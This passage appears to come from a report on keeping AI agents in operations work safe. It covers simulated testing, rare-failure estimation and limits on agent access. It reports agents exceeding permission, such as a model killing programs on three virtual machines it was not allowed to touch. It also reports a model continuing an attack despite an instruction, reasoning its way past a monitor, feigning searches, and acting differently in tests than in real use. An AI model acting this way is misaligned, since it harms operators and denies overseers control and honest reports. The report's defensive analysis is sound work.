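Replaying an agent's work is harder because its commands need realistic responses, and running them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers used a second language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model, used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

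That experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, so this safeguard has at least been tested on agents. A more capable model might still detect differences that the judge missed.

Realistic tests don't always produce accurate forecasts. In chat, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Over all 20 behaviors, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. Operators most need to know about large changes, and the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

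### How rare a failure tests can measure

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the same limit applied to actions, a failure at that rate would occur about every two days at a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

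Researchers are trying to measure rarer failures with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then reweight its outputs, much as engineers reweight past logs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples from the copy are failures, and each was 10,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Each then counts as 0.0001 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Seeing ten such failures from the original model would take about 10 million samples.

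The main difficulty is making a copy that fails in all the ways the original might. If the copy nearly always fails in one way, it may miss the others, and the estimate will probably be too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the copy by steering the model's internal activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the copy's weights instead and doesn't need an example of the failure to start with.

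Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one type of event with probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, about 95% of the estimates for such rare events were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million, which is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one.

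The two models in these tests had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate covered one fixed prompt, whereas an agent meets many different situations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 language models would consume extreme amounts of resources, and found that the frequency varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that a change in how people use a model can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. These methods work on small models in controlled tests, but we don't yet know whether they could estimate how often an agent would delete a production database.

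### What each safeguard needs

In the table below, "needs" means that a safeguard largely fails without the premise, and "helps" means that the premise makes the safeguard more useful or limits the damage from its mistakes. The ratings are inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Fallback | Correctness | Reversibility | Measurement | Recurrence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
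| Hinting | needs | needs | helps | needs | helps | – |
| Reliability filters | needs | helps | helps | needs | needs | needs |
| Shadow evaluation | needs | – | – | needs | needs | needs |
| Conservative policy improvement | needs | helps | helps | needs | needs | needs |
| Live monitoring with reversal | needs | helps | needs | needs | helps | – |

Reliability filters, shadow evaluation and conservative policy improvement all use past results to predict what the controller will do next. An agent that behaves differently in tests than in real use could undermine all three. Hinting and live monitoring don't have this weakness, because hinting restricts the agent's actions, which limits the damage whatever it intends, and monitoring measures what it does in real use. An operator who doubts the tests should therefore allow an agent only actions that are harmless or easy to reverse.

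Combining safeguards helps less when they share a weakness. Dung and Mai raise this issue for AI safety methods in general in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, since developers increasingly combine imperfect methods in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of bad actions, only 0.1% get past all three when the misses are independent, but the share could be close to 10% when all three rely on the same misleading test results.

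Researchers have tested versions of four of these safeguards on language models that take actions. TuxBot and LumOS restrict an agent to approved settings, and LumOS also measures and reverses changes. ReGuard filters actions in simulation, and OpenAI's replayed coding sessions are a form of shadow evaluation. It is still only an inference that the guarantees of conservative policy improvement carry over to general-purpose agents. SPIBB, one such method, needs many records of the same action in the same state, but an agent that writes its own commands may never repeat one exactly.

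### Agents that follow rules, explain and ask

Agents also have abilities that learned optimizers lack. An administrator can tell an agent in one sentence not to touch the payroll system in the last week of the month, whereas Bao would need new code. An agent can describe its plan before acting, so a person can reject a bad one. It can also ask for help with an unfamiliar problem. ActPlane's tests partly support this, because agents usually complied once they received an explanation.

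AISI's experiments were a harder test of written instructions. When an agent on a long task runs out of space for its working text, it writes a summary and continues from it. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

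The instruction clearly helped, but 3 in 25 is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. A rule that works this often is useful for preferences, such as when to schedule maintenance, but inadequate for a ban on deleting backups.

An agent's answers about a rule are a poor predictor of whether it will follow the rule. In one comparison of seven models, six often continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

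Explanations can also mislead. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many real programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have justified the attack. The researchers add that Anthropic's monitor probably would have missed similar behavior in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A reviewer should therefore check the facts behind an explanation, such as which database a volume belongs to, and not just whether it sounds sensible.

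These experiments were unusually demanding because the models were working on hacking tasks without their usual safeguards, and the instruction was in a summary rather than in the operator's own message. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to do so in ordinary use, where nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack. But agents can exceed their instructions during routine work too. In a case OpenAI described, a user had allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and killed the programs running on them.

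That case also shows the weakness of letting an agent decide when to ask. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them dangerous, and recognizes 95% of the dangerous ones. Each day it will ask about 19 and carry out one without asking. If the system itself requires approval for those 20, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each needs 100 minutes a day. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 83 hours, so the operator has to choose which types of action need approval.

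Asking for approval can partly make up for a missing fallback or an unfamiliar situation, if a competent person has time to review the request. It can also prevent some irreversible mistakes. It can't make up for an agent behaving differently in tests than in real use, because the agent may also follow rules and ask questions differently in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for obeying restrictions and respecting warnings. These are useful, but the agent could behave differently in them too.

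### Three agents

The ratings in the table are inferences from applying the premises to three hypothetical agents. One can only create and drop indexes, one can only restart services, and one has full administrator access.

| Premise | Chooses indexes | Restarts failing services | Has full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Holds: keep the current indexes | Mostly holds: fixed restart rules or an engineer | Weak: an engineer must first find out what changed |
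| Correctness | Holds for ordinary indexes | Partly holds: a restart can lose unsaved work | Fails |
| Reversibility | Holds, though rebuilding an index takes time | Partly holds: the service returns, but lost work may not | Fails |
| Measurement | Mostly holds, within days | Fast, but the cause is often unclear | Fails if the agent can change the logs |
| Recurrence | Mostly holds | Holds for common faults | Often fails |
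| Consistency | Uncertain, but matters little | Uncertain, but limits can contain the harm | Uncertain, and matters most |

Azure's process for testing and dropping indexes should work for the index agent, because it measures an index the same way no matter who recommended it. The operator should exclude unique indexes, which can make an insert fail because they reject duplicate values. Limits on storage and on the number of new indexes per day would also help. Azure has tested the process on a very large scale, and the TuxBot study tested an agent with a similarly narrow interface. It is a fairly safe inference that the two would work together. Individual users could still have slow queries before the system drops a bad index.

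The restart agent's recovery rate can overstate how much it helps. If 70% of failing services recover after a restart but 60% would have recovered anyway, the restarts helped in only 10 cases out of 100. Engineers can measure the restarts' effect by delaying them for a few minutes in a random half of the less urgent cases.

The operator can also limit the harm from mistaken restarts. Suppose a service runs as 20 identical copies, a restart takes one minute, and the system allows one restart every ten minutes. Even if the agent restarts healthy copies all day, it removes at most 5% of the service's capacity at a time and 0.5% on average. Once the agent reaches the limit, the system should call an engineer. Restarting a service should require approval if it could lose a payment or other unsaved work. This design applies the lessons of hinting and monitoring, but the experiments on Linux settings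 didn't test it.

None of the five safeguards is adequate for an agent with full access. A filter has too few similar cases to learn from, the agent can alter the monitor, and a reversal may come too late. An agent that destroyed a company's data once in a million tasks would do so about every three years if it ran 1,000 tasks a day. That rate is too low for OpenAI's simulation to measure.

The operator can usually avoid granting full access by dividing the work. The agent can diagnose problems with read-only access to logs that contain no passwords, then use the index and restart tools for routine repairs. For anything else, it can request a permission that covers one named task and expires within the hour. If an emergency requires full access, an engineer should approve each destructive command, and the backups should be in an account the agent can't reach.
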